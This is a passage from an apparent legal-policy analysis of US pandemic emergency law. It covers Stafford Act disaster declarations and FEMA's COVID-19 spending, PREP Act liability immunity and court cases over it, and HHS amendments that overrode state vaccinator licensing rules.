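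Much of this confusion came from drafting, and Congress could reduce it without giving one official all the powers. Section 1135 already requires the Secretary to tell Congress how long a waiver will last. Congress could similarly require officials to publish the declaration each waiver depends on and the date the waiver will end. With that information, a hospital in April 2023 would have known whether it could keep its extra beds.

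## The Stafford Act: disaster aid for all fifty states

Waivers excused hospitals from certain rules but did not pay for tests, protective equipment or temporary wards. States could claim much of the money for these under the Stafford Act. By March 2024, FEMA had committed $125.3 billion to COVID-19 under the Act, according to GAO's *FEMA's COVID-19 Assistance* (2024).

The Act is best suited to a disaster that damages property in one part of the country. A governor finds that the state cannot cope and asks the President for help, and FEMA assesses the damage. In 2020 every state needed help at once, and there was no physical damage to assess.

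### Emergencies and major disasters

Governors usually request Stafford Act declarations, whether for an emergency or a major disaster. Under Section 501(b), the President may declare an emergency without a request if the federal government has primary responsibility for the response. Section 401, which governs major disasters, has no such exception.

An emergency declaration makes fewer kinds of aid available. FEMA may also spend more than $5 million on a single emergency only if the President finds that there is a continuing and immediate risk, that the need for more aid is immediate, and that help will not otherwise arrive in time. The President must then report to Congress. Major disasters have no spending cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Declarations for COVID-19 FAQ* sets out what each declaration can offer and what the President had authorized by April 22, 2020:

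| Form of aid | Emergency | Major disaster | Authorized for COVID-19 by April 22, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency protective measures | Yes | Yes | Every state |
| Debris removal | Yes | Yes | None |
| Repair of public facilities | No | Yes | None |
| Housing and other needs of households | Yes | Yes | None |
| Crisis counseling | No | Yes | Ten states |
| Disaster unemployment aid and legal services | No | Yes | None |
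| Grants to reduce future disaster losses | No | Yes | None; requests under review |

The Act defines an emergency broadly enough to include a public health incident. Its definition of a major disaster is narrower and covers natural catastrophes, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. It lists examples of natural catastrophes, such as hurricanes, earthquakes, snowstorms and droughts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Stafford Act Emergency Declaration for COVID-19* points out that infectious disease is not on the list. The President must also judge the damage severe enough to warrant federal help beyond what states, local governments and relief organizations can provide.

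Whether a pandemic qualifies depends mainly on how one reads that list. The examples follow the word "including," so a lawyer can argue that they only illustrate the category, and that a virus that kills many thousands of people is a natural catastrophe in the ordinary sense. The other side can respond that every example is a physical event, such as a storm or an earthquake, and that Congress knew about epidemics in 1988 and could have listed them.

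Before 2020, no President had approved a major disaster declaration for an infectious disease. When Trump invited governors to request declarations for COVID-19, he wrote that, given the severity of the disaster, such requests "may be appropriate," but he did not argue that the Stafford Act covered infectious diseases. He then approved a request from every state, in practice adopting the broader reading of the Act, under which it does. A later President could still adopt the narrower reading and refuse a similar request.

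### From the first declaration to the fiftieth state

On March 13, 2020, Trump used Section 501(b) to declare a Stafford Act emergency throughout the country. He also proclaimed a national emergency under a different act that day. Earlier presidents had used Section 501(b) for the Oklahoma City bombing and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, where federal responsibility was fairly obvious because the disasters had destroyed federal property.

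Applying the Stafford Act to a pandemic required more justification. In a letter that the White House published, Trump noted that 32 states had already declared their own emergencies. He argued that the virus came from abroad, that fighting it involved federal powers over borders and commerce, and that only the federal government could coordinate a response of this size.

That reasoning would fit almost any serious disease that arrived from another country and crossed state lines, so a President could probably use it in most future pandemics without waiting for a governor. It is also a little odd, because the Constitution leaves most public health orders to the states. But the declaration offered states money without ordering them to do anything, so governors had little reason to object. Each state still had to sign an agreement with FEMA before it could receive aid.

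New York requested a major disaster declaration on March 17, and Trump approved it on March 20. He approved declarations for Washington and California two days later. The last state approval, Wyoming's, came 22 days after New York's, on April 11. All fifty states were then under a major disaster declaration for the first time, according to The Hill's *All 50 states under disaster declaration for first time in US history* (2020). There were eventually 59 declarations, including those for the District of Columbia, five territories and three tribes.

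At first these declarations added little to the kinds of aid states could receive. The March 13 emergency declaration already allowed FEMA to reimburse protective measures such as emergency operations centers, testing, medical supplies and temporary hospitals, and the first major disaster declarations authorized the same measures. By late April, the only addition was crisis counseling. It became more widely available after April 28, when FEMA's administrator gained authority to approve it without sending each request to the President.

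The major disaster declarations mattered more for which money FEMA could use. FEMA pays for Stafford Act aid from the Disaster Relief Fund, which Congress divides into separate amounts. At the beginning of March 2020, the fund had about $41.6 billion for major disasters and roughly $600 million for emergencies. Without the governors' requests, FEMA would have had to start a national response with the $600 million. Congress eased this problem in late March by adding $15 billion that FEMA could use for either purpose.

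FEMA could not cover costs that insurance or another federal agency would pay. For-profit businesses could not apply, although a state could hire them and claim the expense. In March 2020, FEMA excluded the cost of treating hospital inpatients. Its rules changed often after that, and its regional officials told GAO they had to rework applications when previously ineligible work became eligible. FEMA (2026) announced more than $17 million in April 2026 for a medical center in Dubuque, Iowa, whose approved costs included inpatient care.

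### The federal share of the bill

The federal government initially paid 75 percent of eligible costs, according to FEMA's *COVID-19 Emergency Declaration* (2020), issued the day after Trump's letter. A state that spent $10 million on eligible testing could get $7.5 million back and had to cover the rest. States usually had to spend the money first, but for large, urgent projects FEMA could commit half of the expected cost at the start.

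President Biden raised the federal share soon after he took office. On January 21, 2021, he ordered full reimbursement for deploying the National Guard and for safely reopening eligible public and nonprofit facilities. A February 2 memorandum extended the 100 percent rate to other protective measures. By June 2021, according to Lee and colleagues, the full rate applied to most eligible costs from January 20, 2020 through September 30, 2021. States could therefore recover their share of what they had already spent.

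FEMA officials told GAO that requests surged after the change. Officials in one state had not applied for this aid until FEMA offered full reimbursement and they had exhausted other sources of money. This suggests that the 25 percent share discouraged some states from applying, but the surge may also reflect the large new costs of the vaccination campaign in the same months.

### What FEMA spent

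By March 2024, FEMA had committed $125.3 billion and paid out $103.6 billion of it. Public Assistance, the program that reimburses governments and certain nonprofits, accounted for $77.1 billion of the commitments. Another $40.6 billion was for aid to individuals, mostly through the lost wages program described below. The rest was for administration and for work that FEMA assigned to other federal agencies. COVID-19 cost the fund more than any of the five costliest hurricanes.

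Thirty days after the first declarations, FEMA estimated that the disaster would cost it a total of $17.6 billion. By March 2024 its estimate was $171.6 billion, nearly ten times as much. FEMA normally estimates costs by inspecting damage and looking at similar past disasters, and neither method worked for the pandemic. It also could not see what states were spending until they submitted claims.

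GAO recommended that FEMA write down what it had learned about estimating the cost of a catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, refused. FEMA officials told the auditors that they did not expect another pandemic. GAO replied that a different kind of nationwide or long-running disaster could create the same difficulties.

Spending has continued since that audit. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026) shows $12.2 billion in new COVID-19 commitments in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and FEMA deferred another $10.9 billion to the next year. The yearly figures since 2020 add up to about $138 billion, but this total is rough because FEMA revises commitments after recording them.

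FEMA stopped covering most new pandemic costs on May 11, 2023. More than three years later, it had finalized 95 percent of its COVID-19 Public Assistance projects, according to a spokesperson quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *FEMA Still Only 95% Finished Settling the Government's Pandemic Bills*. The spokesperson blamed lapses in congressional funding for the delay. The rule against paying twice also slowed the work, because FEMA had to check whether patients or insurers had already paid hospitals for the same care. By April 2026, those reviews had recovered roughly $8 billion.

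### Lost wages and funerals

The most inventive use of the Stafford Act came on August 8, 2020, when Trump authorized FEMA to spend up to $44 billion on Lost Wages Assistance, a supplement for people already receiving unemployment insurance. States had to contribute 25 percent of the cost.

His legal basis was Section 408(e)(2), which allows aid for necessary expenses and serious needs caused by a disaster. FEMA usually uses it to help people replace belongings or pay medical and funeral bills. One can fairly call a lost wage a serious need. But the Act already had a separate program, Disaster Unemployment Assistance, which helps only people who cannot get regular unemployment insurance and limits how much they receive. FEMA said it chose Section 408(e)(2) because of those limits. A critic could reasonably answer that Congress had already decided how far disaster aid should replace wages,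 and that the President used a general phrase to get around that decision.

The program was a stopgap for legislation. Under the President's memorandum, payments would end once Congress enacted a similar benefit, FEMA had spent $44 billion, or the Disaster Relief Fund fell to $25 billion, and no later than December 27, 2020. The money ran out well before then, and according to Lee and colleagues, payments in every participating state had ended by September 6. The Congressional Research Service puts FEMA's fiscal year 2020 commitments for the program at roughly $42 billion. GAO later counted $36.5 billion, probably because FEMA had reduced some of the original commitments.

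Funeral assistance had a firmer legal basis because Congress specifically ordered it. FEMA already paid for funerals as part of ordinary disaster aid, but it had never had to do so for a national epidemic. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, provided $2 billion and required FEMA to cover the full cost of eligible funeral expenses through the end of 2020. The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 removed that time limit and added $50 billion to the Disaster Relief Fund for major disasters, including these funerals. FEMA began taking applications on April 12, 2021, and had committed $3.5 billion by March 2024.

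### Did it matter that governors had to ask?

The requirement that a governor request a major disaster declaration did little to restrain the federal government in 2020. Every governor wanted the money, and the President had encouraged them to ask for it. The requests also made possible programs that governors could not have foreseen. New York's governor asked for help with an outbreak in March, and Trump later used the same declaration to supplement unemployment benefits through the lost wages program. States and territories could choose whether to join that program, and South Dakota and American Samoa did not.

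The requirement also did not cause serious delay. FEMA processed requests within days, and states that had not yet applied could already be reimbursed under the March 13 emergency declaration. FEMA also counted eligible costs from January 20, before either declaration, so a state did not lose money by applying in April. States waited much longer for FEMA to review and pay their claims than for the President to approve their requests.

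Governors did not have to compete for disaster declarations, because one state's approval did not reduce another's chances. Some governors described bidding wars in spring 2020, but over medical supplies. Although every state could get a declaration, Public Assistance funding depended on what governments chose to buy and claim, which helps explain some large differences between states. By March 2024, FEMA had committed about $596 million in COVID-19 aid to Vermont and $427 million to Alabama, which has nearly eight times as many people.

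All major disasters draw on the same fund, which created some competition for its money. When the balance ran low in August 2023, FEMA paused new commitments that were not essential to save or sustain lives until Congress supplied more money that autumn, and states had to wait for reimbursement. A state rebuilding after a flood could therefore wait longer partly because other states were still submitting pandemic bills.

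The President can also deny a request. That discretion hardly mattered in spring 2020, when Trump approved every state's request, but it has become more contentious since. An Associated Press analysis summarized in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) found that Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states.

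Cohen (2026), in *The Trump administration is about to release billions in disaster aid*, reported that FEMA was releasing more than $5 billion but leaving out several Democratic-led states, and that Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota were still waiting for tens of millions of dollars in COVID-19 funds. Cohen relied on four unnamed sources. FEMA denied any political motive and said it chose projects that were ready and met its criteria. If FEMA refuses to add a form of aid to an existing declaration, the governor can appeal once, but FEMA also decides the appeal, and that decision is final.

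## Immunity from lawsuits under the PREP Act

FEMA could reimburse a state for running a vaccination clinic, while the PREP Act protected the clinic's staff if a patient sued them. A declaration under the Act makes "covered persons," such as vaccine makers and pharmacists, immune from nearly all lawsuits over losses connected with "covered countermeasures," which include vaccines, drugs and tests.

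### The declaration and its limits

The U.S. Code allows a PREP Act declaration when there is an emergency or a credible risk of one, whether or not a Section 319 emergency is in effect, so the immunity can outlast a Section 319 emergency. In December 2024, 19 months after the Section 319 emergency for COVID-19 ended, HHS extended immunity for COVID-19 vaccines through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service.

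The only factor the Act requires the Secretary to consider before issuing a declaration is the desirability of encouraging the product's development, sale and use. The Act does not require the Secretary to consider the interests of people the product might injure.

For each countermeasure, the declaration must identify the disease, the period of immunity, and the population and area covered. The Secretary can also restrict immunity to products distributed in a particular way. But the Act lets a declaration cover everyone everywhere and end at a milestone instead of on a date. Azar's declaration for COVID-19 had no geographic limit, but it covered only activities related to a federal agreement or authorized by a public authority as part of its response. The Secretary can later amend any part of a declaration, but cannot withdraw immunity for products that people have already used.

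No federal or state court may review these decisions. An injured patient therefore cannot argue in court that there was no emergency, or that extending immunity for five years was unreasonable. Judges can still decide whether the Act covers a particular defendant and claim.

There is a reasonable case for this bar on review, because a company deciding whether to build a vaccine factory needs to know that a judge will not cancel its immunity after millions of people have been vaccinated. But the bar leaves Congress as the only outside check. The Secretary must send congressional committees the reasons for a declaration within 30 days, which is more than Section 319 requires. Even if the committees find those reasons weak, Congress would have to pass a law to end the immunity.

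### A pharmacist, a patient and a vaccine

Suppose that in November 2021 a chain-store pharmacist gives a woman a COVID-19 vaccine that the FDA has authorized for emergency use. He does not check her records, which show a serious allergy to an ingredient in the vaccine, and she has a reaction that causes permanent brain damage. Ordinarily, she could sue him and his employer for negligence.

The pharmacist is a covered person because he is a licensed health professional whom state law allows to give the vaccine, which the Act calls a "qualified person." His employer is covered as a distributor, a term that includes retail pharmacies. The Act also covers the vaccine's maker and the maker's suppliers, contractors and parent company. It covers the federal government and "program planners," meaning state and local governments and anyone who supervises a vaccination program, advises it or provides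 a building for it. The employees and agents of all these businesses and bodies are covered as well.

The vaccine is a covered countermeasure because the FDA has authorized it for emergency use. Approved products for fighting a pandemic can also qualify, as can some products still in clinical trials, treatments for the side effects of these products, and certain respirators. A routine tetanus booster is not covered, so the woman could have sued the pharmacist if he had been equally careless with one.

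Giving an injection is plainly a covered activity. Azar's declaration also covered the manufacture, testing, development, distribution and use of countermeasures. It defined "administration" to include managing the place where people receive a countermeasure, even its security and queues, so the woman might also be unable to sue over how the store organized its line. The required federal agreement exists in this case because the federal government bought the vaccine.

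Her injury counts as a "loss," which the Act defines as "any type of loss," including death, physical or emotional injury, fear of injury, property damage, and business interruption.

The loss must also have a causal relationship with the use of the countermeasure, including through its design, labeling, marketing or sale. The woman's reaction to the vaccine easily meets this test. In *Cowen v. Walgreen Co.* (2022), a customer said she was given a COVID-19 vaccine instead of the flu vaccine she wanted. She argued that her injuries could have followed any vaccination or medical procedure at the pharmacy. A federal court in Oklahoma dismissed her claim because her alleged injuries came from a covered vaccine.

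Finally, the vaccination must fall within the declaration's period and be for the disease it names. The law presumes that the vaccination was for that disease unless someone proves otherwise. To keep his immunity, the pharmacist, unlike the maker, must also show that the woman belonged to the declared population and area, or that he could reasonably have believed she did.

A court would therefore dismiss the woman's negligence claim, probably long before trial. If the judge wrongly let it proceed, the defendants could appeal immediately, because the Act protects them from the lawsuit itself as well as from paying damages. The woman could apply to a federal compensation fund or try to prove willful misconduct.

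### The exception for willful misconduct

To prove willful misconduct, the woman must show that the pharmacist acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew he had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Under the Act, this standard is stricter than negligence or recklessness. Forgetting to check her records would not be willful misconduct. Even if he noticed the allergy and went ahead because the line was long, he would probably escape liability, since his purpose was to save time.

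The misconduct must have caused death or serious physical injury, and the woman needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. According to the Congressional Research Service, she must also apply to the compensation fund before suing and cannot sue if she accepts its money.

She can sue only in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, wherever she lives. Her complaint must be under oath and describe each wrongful act in detail, and she must attach medical records and a statement from a doctor who did not treat her. A panel of three judges then considers any motion to dismiss. She cannot demand documents or testimony from the defendants until the court has ruled on that motion and any immediate appeal is over. This is a serious obstacle when the case depends on what the pharmacist knew and intended, because he and his employer may hold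 most of the evidence.

In 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington revived a lawsuit by parents who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for the death of their 14-year-old daughter, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Vacates COVID Vaccine PREP Act Suit Dismissal As Violating Act* (2026). A single judge had dismissed their willful misconduct claims, which the PREP Act allows only a three-judge court to do.

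The Act provides two further defenses. A pharmacist or program planner who follows the Secretary's guidance has not committed willful misconduct, provided that health authorities receive notice of the injury within seven days of its discovery. Manufacturers and distributors have a stronger defense. Conduct regulated by federal law does not count as willful misconduct unless HHS or the Attorney General has brought an enforcement action over it that ended in a penalty or another listed remedy. A patient with excellent evidence against a manufacturer can therefore lose because the government chose not to bring an enforcement action.

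### Children vaccinated without consent

Some of the hardest cases concern children vaccinated against their parents' wishes. In November 2021 a school in Brattleboro, Vermont, held a vaccination clinic with the state health department. According to their complaint, Dario and Shujen Politella had told the school not to vaccinate their six-year-old son. Someone took him out of class and gave him a label with another child's name. He protested, "Dad said no," but clinic workers vaccinated him anyway. The school later apologized. His parents sued for battery, negligence and fraud, among other claims, but did not allege that the vaccine had harmed him.

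The Vermont Supreme Court ruled against the parents in July 2024. In *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District*, Justice Carroll (2024) reasoned that the state and the school district were program planners and that the individual defendants were their employees or agents. Taking the boy from class was part of running the clinic, and the declaration was in force. The parents objected that the staff had no training in consent and that Vermont's own emergency had ended, but neither point was relevant under the Act.

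The ruling did not permit schools to vaccinate children without parental consent, as ABC News' *Vermont ruling does not say schools can vaccinate children without parental consent* explained after false claims spread online. State consent rules still existed, but the parents could not sue these defendants for breaking them. That distinction may matter little to a family whose only practical way to enforce a rule is a lawsuit.

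Other state courts had reached similar results. A New York appeals court dismissed a suit over an H1N1 flu vaccination in 2012, and a Kansas court ordered the dismissal of a suit against Walmart in 2023. Maine's highest court upheld immunity for a school clinic, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Hogan v. Lincoln Medical Partners* (2025).

In March 2025 the North Carolina Supreme Court allowed part of such a case to continue. Tanner Smith, who was 14, had gone to a clinic at his school for a COVID-19 test. According to the complaint, staff could not reach his mother by phone, and one worker told another to vaccinate him despite his objection. Smith and his mother, Emily Happel, sued for battery and for violations of their rights under the state constitution.

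Chief Justice Newby (2025), in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education*, agreed that the Act barred the battery claim but allowed the constitutional claims to proceed. He noted that Congress had granted immunity only from "claims for loss." The Act's examples of loss, such as injury and damaged property, are harms for which people ordinarily sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He therefore read "loss" to exclude violations of constitutional rights. He also thought Congress could not have meant to protect officials who deliberately violated such rights, and warned that the opposite reading would protect a state employee who vaccinated an unconscious patient.

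Two justices dissented. Justice Berger joined the result but questioned whether the Act should protect intentional wrongs at all, according to Carolina Journal's *Split NC Supreme Court permits teen's forced COVID vaccination suit*.

The Politellas' claim under their state's constitution failed along with their other claims. Carroll examined who the defendants were, what product they used and how it was connected to the claims, but did not separately ask whether a violated right was a "loss," the question that decided the North Carolina case.

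A federal appeals court has since rejected Newby's reading of the word. Brianne Dressen joined an AstraZeneca vaccine trial in 2020 and suffered debilitating injuries. She sued for breach of contract because the consent form said the company would pay for the treatment of research injuries. In July 2026, Judge Hartz (2026) held in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB* that "any type of loss" includes losses from a broken contract. He pointed out that in October 2005, about two months before the PREP Act became law, Congress had expressly allowed certain contract claims in an immunity law for gun makers. The PREP Act has no such exception. The court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether AstraZeneca had waived its immunity in the consent form.

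Hartz has the better argument about the word "loss." Congress wrote "any type of loss, including" before its examples, which suggests that it did not want the examples to narrow the term. Newby acknowledged that courts usually apply the rule he relied on only when the general word comes after the examples. Newby's result could still be right, because courts often hesitate to assume that Congress has displaced state law without saying so clearly, and there is a strong case for that caution when a constitutional right is at stake. Even then, the result would help relatively few people, because a constitutional claim requires a violation by the government or someone acting for it. The woman in the pharmacy could not bring one.

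### Texas's suit against Pfizer

Texas tested the Act with a consumer-protection claim rather than a claim for vaccine injury. In November 2023 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Pfizer under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, accusing the company of misleading the public about how well its COVID-19 vaccine worked (The Texas Tribune, *Texas attorney general sues Pfizer, claiming vaccines didn't end pandemic quickly enough*, 2023).

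A federal judge dismissed the suit on December 30, 2024. In a two-page order, *State of Texas v. Pfizer, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), the court held that Pfizer was immune under the PREP Act, that federal law preempted the state's claims, and that Pfizer's statements were not connected to any "trade or commerce" or consumer transaction. The court relied on Pfizer's briefs for its reasoning.

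In its main brief, which Bexis (2025) quotes on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, Pfizer argued that Texas was trying to hold it liable for matters such as the vaccine's design, testing and effectiveness. Those matters fall within the activities the Act protects. In its reply brief, Pfizer argued that immunity also covers claims for loss that concern compliance with state laws. On the consumer law, it argued that Texas had no part in the transactions because the federal government had bought the vaccine.

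The Act's protection of "marketing" and "promotion" helps Pfizer considerably, but the order does not identify the loss for which Texas was suing. A state may sue a company for deception to punish or stop it, without claiming that anyone was injured. If "claims for loss" includes such suits, the Act limits state law enforcement as well as private lawsuits.

Texas appealed on January 8, 2025 (HarrisMartin, *Texas AG Appealing Dismissal of COVID-19 Vaccine Case Against Pfizer*). The appeal was still pending that June, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Pfizer (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Texas v. Pfizer Inc*, 2025). Because the judge gave other grounds for dismissal, Pfizer could win without the appeals court ruling on what "loss" means.

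### Do vaccine makers need immunity?

The argument for immunity is based on the scale of an emergency vaccine campaign, in which a company may have to supply hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knows about the rarest side effects. At that scale, even a very safe vaccine would injure some people, and many more would fall ill by coincidence soon after a dose. If the company cannot predict or insure the cost of the lawsuits, it may choose to make other products instead.

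The best historical evidence comes from 1976, when federal officials feared a swine flu pandemic and planned to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers, who would not supply it without protection from lawsuits. In August Congress passed a law under which injured people would sue the federal government instead of the makers. The program vaccinated more than 40 million people, but officials stopped it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came, and the government faced several thousand injury claims.

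This episode supports the claim that manufacturers may refuse to supply a vaccine if they have to bear the legal risk, but it does not show that they need immunity as broad as the PREP Act's. Manufacturers supplied the vaccine under the 1976 law even though it still let injured people go to court and let the government recover its costs from negligent manufacturers.

The evidence from COVID-19 is weaker. Pfizer told the Texas court that it had relied on the Act's protections when it developed its vaccine in record time. That may be true, but Pfizer was defending its immunity and had reason to say so. The federal government was also a very large customer of Pfizer's, so it is hard to know how much difference immunity made.

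The main objection is that people take less care when they do not have to pay for their mistakes. Lawsuits give a pharmacy chain a financial reason to check allergies and a clinic a reason to check names. The PREP Act removes much of that incentive, even for gross negligence. Supporters can answer that the FDA still regulates vaccines, that states still license pharmacists, and that a company with a dangerous product risks its reputation. These safeguards work better against a defective vaccine than against a single mistake at a school clinic.

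The consent cases show that people made serious mistakes while they had immunity, but not that immunity made them careless, since clinics also make mistakes when they can be sued. Testing whether immunity had that effect would require comparing error rates in similar clinics with and without it, which is difficult when one federal declaration covers the whole country.

The argument about supply is also weaker for clinics than for manufacturers. Pfizer probably would not have withheld its vaccine because a school might be sued for confusing two children, but a school district might have refused to host the clinic, and volunteers might have stayed home. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting clinic workers from claims over ordinary mistakes while letting parents sue when staff knowingly ignore a refusal of consent. Under that rule, the Politellas might still have lost, since the clinic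 seems to have mistaken their son for another child, but Emily Happel would have had a strong case for battery.

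## How amendments to the PREP Act declaration widened immunity and overrode state law

HHS amended its PREP Act declaration, which protected Pfizer and the school clinics, 12 times between April 2020 and December 2024. The first two amendments added products. Later ones let pharmacists, dental students, veterinarians and retired nurses give vaccines even where state licensing law did not allow it.

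The Act lets the Secretary amend a declaration "at any time" by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, according to the second amendment. HHS did not ask for public comments before amending the declaration. By contrast, the FDA published a draft of its guidance on choosing brand names for drugs in 2014 and revised it after reading comments, even though the guidance is not binding (Federal Register 2020).

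HHS also backdated most of the second amendment, issued in June 2020, and the fourth, issued in December 2020, to February 4, 2020. It described many of these changes as clarifications of what the declaration already meant. If they were additions, they could have taken away claims that injured people already had.

### The twelve amendments

The Congressional Research Service summarizes the changes, and HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) lists their dates.

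| Date | What HHS added | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2020 (original) | Tests, drugs, vaccines and devices used against COVID-19 | Barred most injury claims |
| April 10, 2020 | Certain respirators, after Congress amended the Act | Barred most claims over them |
| June 4, 2020 | Products that limit indirect harm from the pandemic | Barred most claims over them |
| August 19, 2020 | Pharmacists and supervised interns who give routine vaccines to children aged 3 to 18 | Overrode stricter state limits |
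| December 3, 2020 | Telehealth across state lines, more private distribution, some decisions not to give a product | Overrode bans on telehealth by clinicians from other states |
| February 2, February 16 and March 11, 2021 | Out-of-state clinicians, people with recently lapsed licenses, more professions, students, federal staff | Overrode licensing rules that would stop them from giving COVID-19 vaccines |
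| August 4, 2021 | Pharmacy technicians and interns who give flu vaccines to adults | Overrode limits on pharmacy staff |
| September 14, 2021 | Pharmacists, interns and technicians who give COVID-19 treatments | Overrode limits on pharmacy staff |
| December 30, 2021 | Pharmacists and interns who give flu vaccines, including outside their home state | Overrode limits on out-of-state pharmacy staff |
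| May 9, 2023 | Immunity through 2024 for many products, with or without an emergency | Kept the pharmacy overrides for COVID-19 vaccines, flu vaccines and COVID-19 tests |
| December 11, 2024 | Five more years of immunity | Kept the same overrides through 2029 |

Two of the 2020 amendments greatly broadened what counted as a COVID-19 countermeasure. The June amendment covered products that limit harm the pandemic "might otherwise cause," and HHS counted shortages as such harm. A drug for an unrelated illness could therefore qualify if the pandemic had made it scarce and the manufacturer would not otherwise have produced the extra supply.

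The August amendment concerned routine childhood vaccines. The CDC had reported that fewer children were getting them, and HHS blamed social distancing and reduced access to care, according to Winston & Strawn's *Third Amendment to PREP Act Declaration Expands Scope of COVID-19 Liability Immunity* (2020). HHS reasoned that lower vaccination would lead to more infectious disease and treated that disease as a threat caused by COVID-19, so a measles vaccine could count as a pandemic countermeasure. But the Congressional Research Service notes that an older federal program continued to govern liability and compensation for injuries from these vaccines. The amendment mainly affected licensing, with HHS using a liability law to change who could vaccinate children.

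### From pharmacists to retired nurses

HHS first set aside state licensing rules to expand testing, without amending the declaration. On April 8, 2020, the office of Brett Giroir, the Assistant Secretary for Health, authorized licensed pharmacists to order and give COVID-19 tests. The declaration already covered people authorized by an "Authority Having Jurisdiction," a public agency responsible for responding to the emergency, and HHS treated Giroir's office as one. Within about two weeks, 19 states had adopted matching policies, according to a pharmacy trade group cited in HHS's *Advisory Opinion 20-02 on the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2020). Pharmacists then asked whether they could test in states that still prohibited it, and HHS said they could.

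The largest expansion came in early 2021, when the government needed people to give the new vaccines. One February amendment extended immunity to federal employees, contractors and volunteers, as the American Hospital Association's *HHS expands PREP Act protection to federal employees, contractors and volunteers* reported. By March the declaration also covered midwives, paramedics, dentists, podiatrists, optometrists, veterinarians, and students in several health professions. HHS's *Seventh Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2021) took effect on March 11, the day HHS issued it.

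Under the March amendment, a nurse who had retired in 2018 and let her license lapse could join her state's COVID-19 vaccination campaign, because her license had been active within the previous five years and she had not lost it through disciplinary action. She had to complete the CDC's vaccine training, hold a current CPR certificate, and have a practicing professional observe her and confirm that she could give injections properly. A working nurse could join another state's campaign without getting a second license.

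To be covered when giving vaccines, pharmacists needed whatever vaccination training their state required, or at least 20 hours of approved training if the state had no rule. Interns and technicians needed practical training, and a technician could vaccinate only while a supervising pharmacist was immediately available. HHS had extended coverage to technicians through guidance in October 2020, ten months before it amended the declaration to include them.

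### How the preemption clause works

Immunity protected these vaccinators if a patient sued, but a state licensing board could still have disciplined them for giving a vaccine without the state's permission. The Justice Department's *Preemption of State and Local Requirements Under a PREP Act Declaration* (2021) acknowledges that immunity probably doesn't cover licensing enforcement, because it applies only to "claims for loss." HHS therefore relied on a separate clause, 42 U.S.C. 247d-6d(b)(8), which displaces certain state laws.

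In North Carolina, for example, state law generally allowed pharmacists to vaccinate only adults, and only with a specific prescription. Suppose a pharmacist there wanted to give an adult a COVID-19 vaccine without such a prescription in January 2021.

The clause bars states and local governments from establishing, enforcing or continuing certain laws about a covered countermeasure, so it applies to North Carolina's existing law as well as any new one. It applies while a declaration is in effect, as Azar's was in January 2021, and afterwards to anything people did in accordance with the declaration.

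The Act preempts a state law only if the law also relates to a listed subject. These subjects range from a product's design to its "administration by qualified persons." The declaration made the pharmacist a qualified person, so a rule about when she may vaccinate clearly meets this test.

Finally, the state law must be "different from, or in conflict with, any requirement applicable under this section." This condition is hard to meet because a declaration recommends products and protects people who use them, but does not require anyone to vaccinate. A pharmacist could obey both North Carolina and HHS by waiting for a prescription.

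The Justice Department conceded that Congress "perhaps could have chosen a better word" than "requirement," but argued that the word includes the conditions a person must meet to receive immunity. North Carolina's rule would stop a pharmacist who met all those conditions, so in the Department's view it conflicted with them.

HHS made a better argument in its May 2020 opinion. The Act defines a qualified person as someone whom state law authorizes to give the product, or someone in a category that the Secretary names. HHS argued that the Secretary would have no reason to name a category if states could still prohibit everyone in it from giving the product.

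That argument is plausible but not conclusive. Congress might have wanted the Secretary to protect people whom state law neither authorized nor prohibited, or to shield volunteers from damages while leaving licensing boards free to discipline them. HHS later stated its own position in the declaration. *Eleventh Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2023) says that the declaration "is a 'requirement' under the PREP Act." That statement does not change the wording of the statute.

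Even on HHS's reading, much state law still applies. Under the May 2020 opinion, the Act displaces rules that "prohibit or effectively prohibit" a qualified person from giving the product, but not every rule about pharmacies. HHS's *Advisory Opinion 20-03* applied the same test to childhood vaccines. The declaration requires pharmacists to follow state rules on keeping records and reporting bad reactions. States can also authorize more people to give vaccines than HHS does.

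### Advisory opinions and the last dose

HHS's general counsel issued six advisory opinions on the Act between April 2020 and January 2021. The first extended immunity to honest mistakes about coverage. Under that opinion, a clinic that used an unauthorized test would be immune if it could reasonably have believed that the test was a covered countermeasure. In an October 2020 opinion, the general counsel said that private businesses could qualify as program planners.

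These opinions were not law, and the May 2020 opinion states that it does not bind HHS or the federal courts. But in December 2020, the declaration's fourth amendment incorporated the advisory opinions and required the declaration to be interpreted in line with them. This made a lawyer's nonbinding views part of a document that the Act shields from judicial review. In the same amendment, HHS asserted a substantial federal interest in a unified national response, citing a Supreme Court case about when federal courts can hear state-law claims. Nursing homes later relied on both the opinions and that assertion when families sued them.

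Under the fourth amendment, immunity could also cover a decision not to give someone a product. HHS gave the example of a health worker who has one dose of vaccine and two people who want it. She gives it to the more vulnerable person, and the other falls ill. HHS reasoned that the second person went without because the first was vaccinated, so the refusal "relates to" the vaccination.

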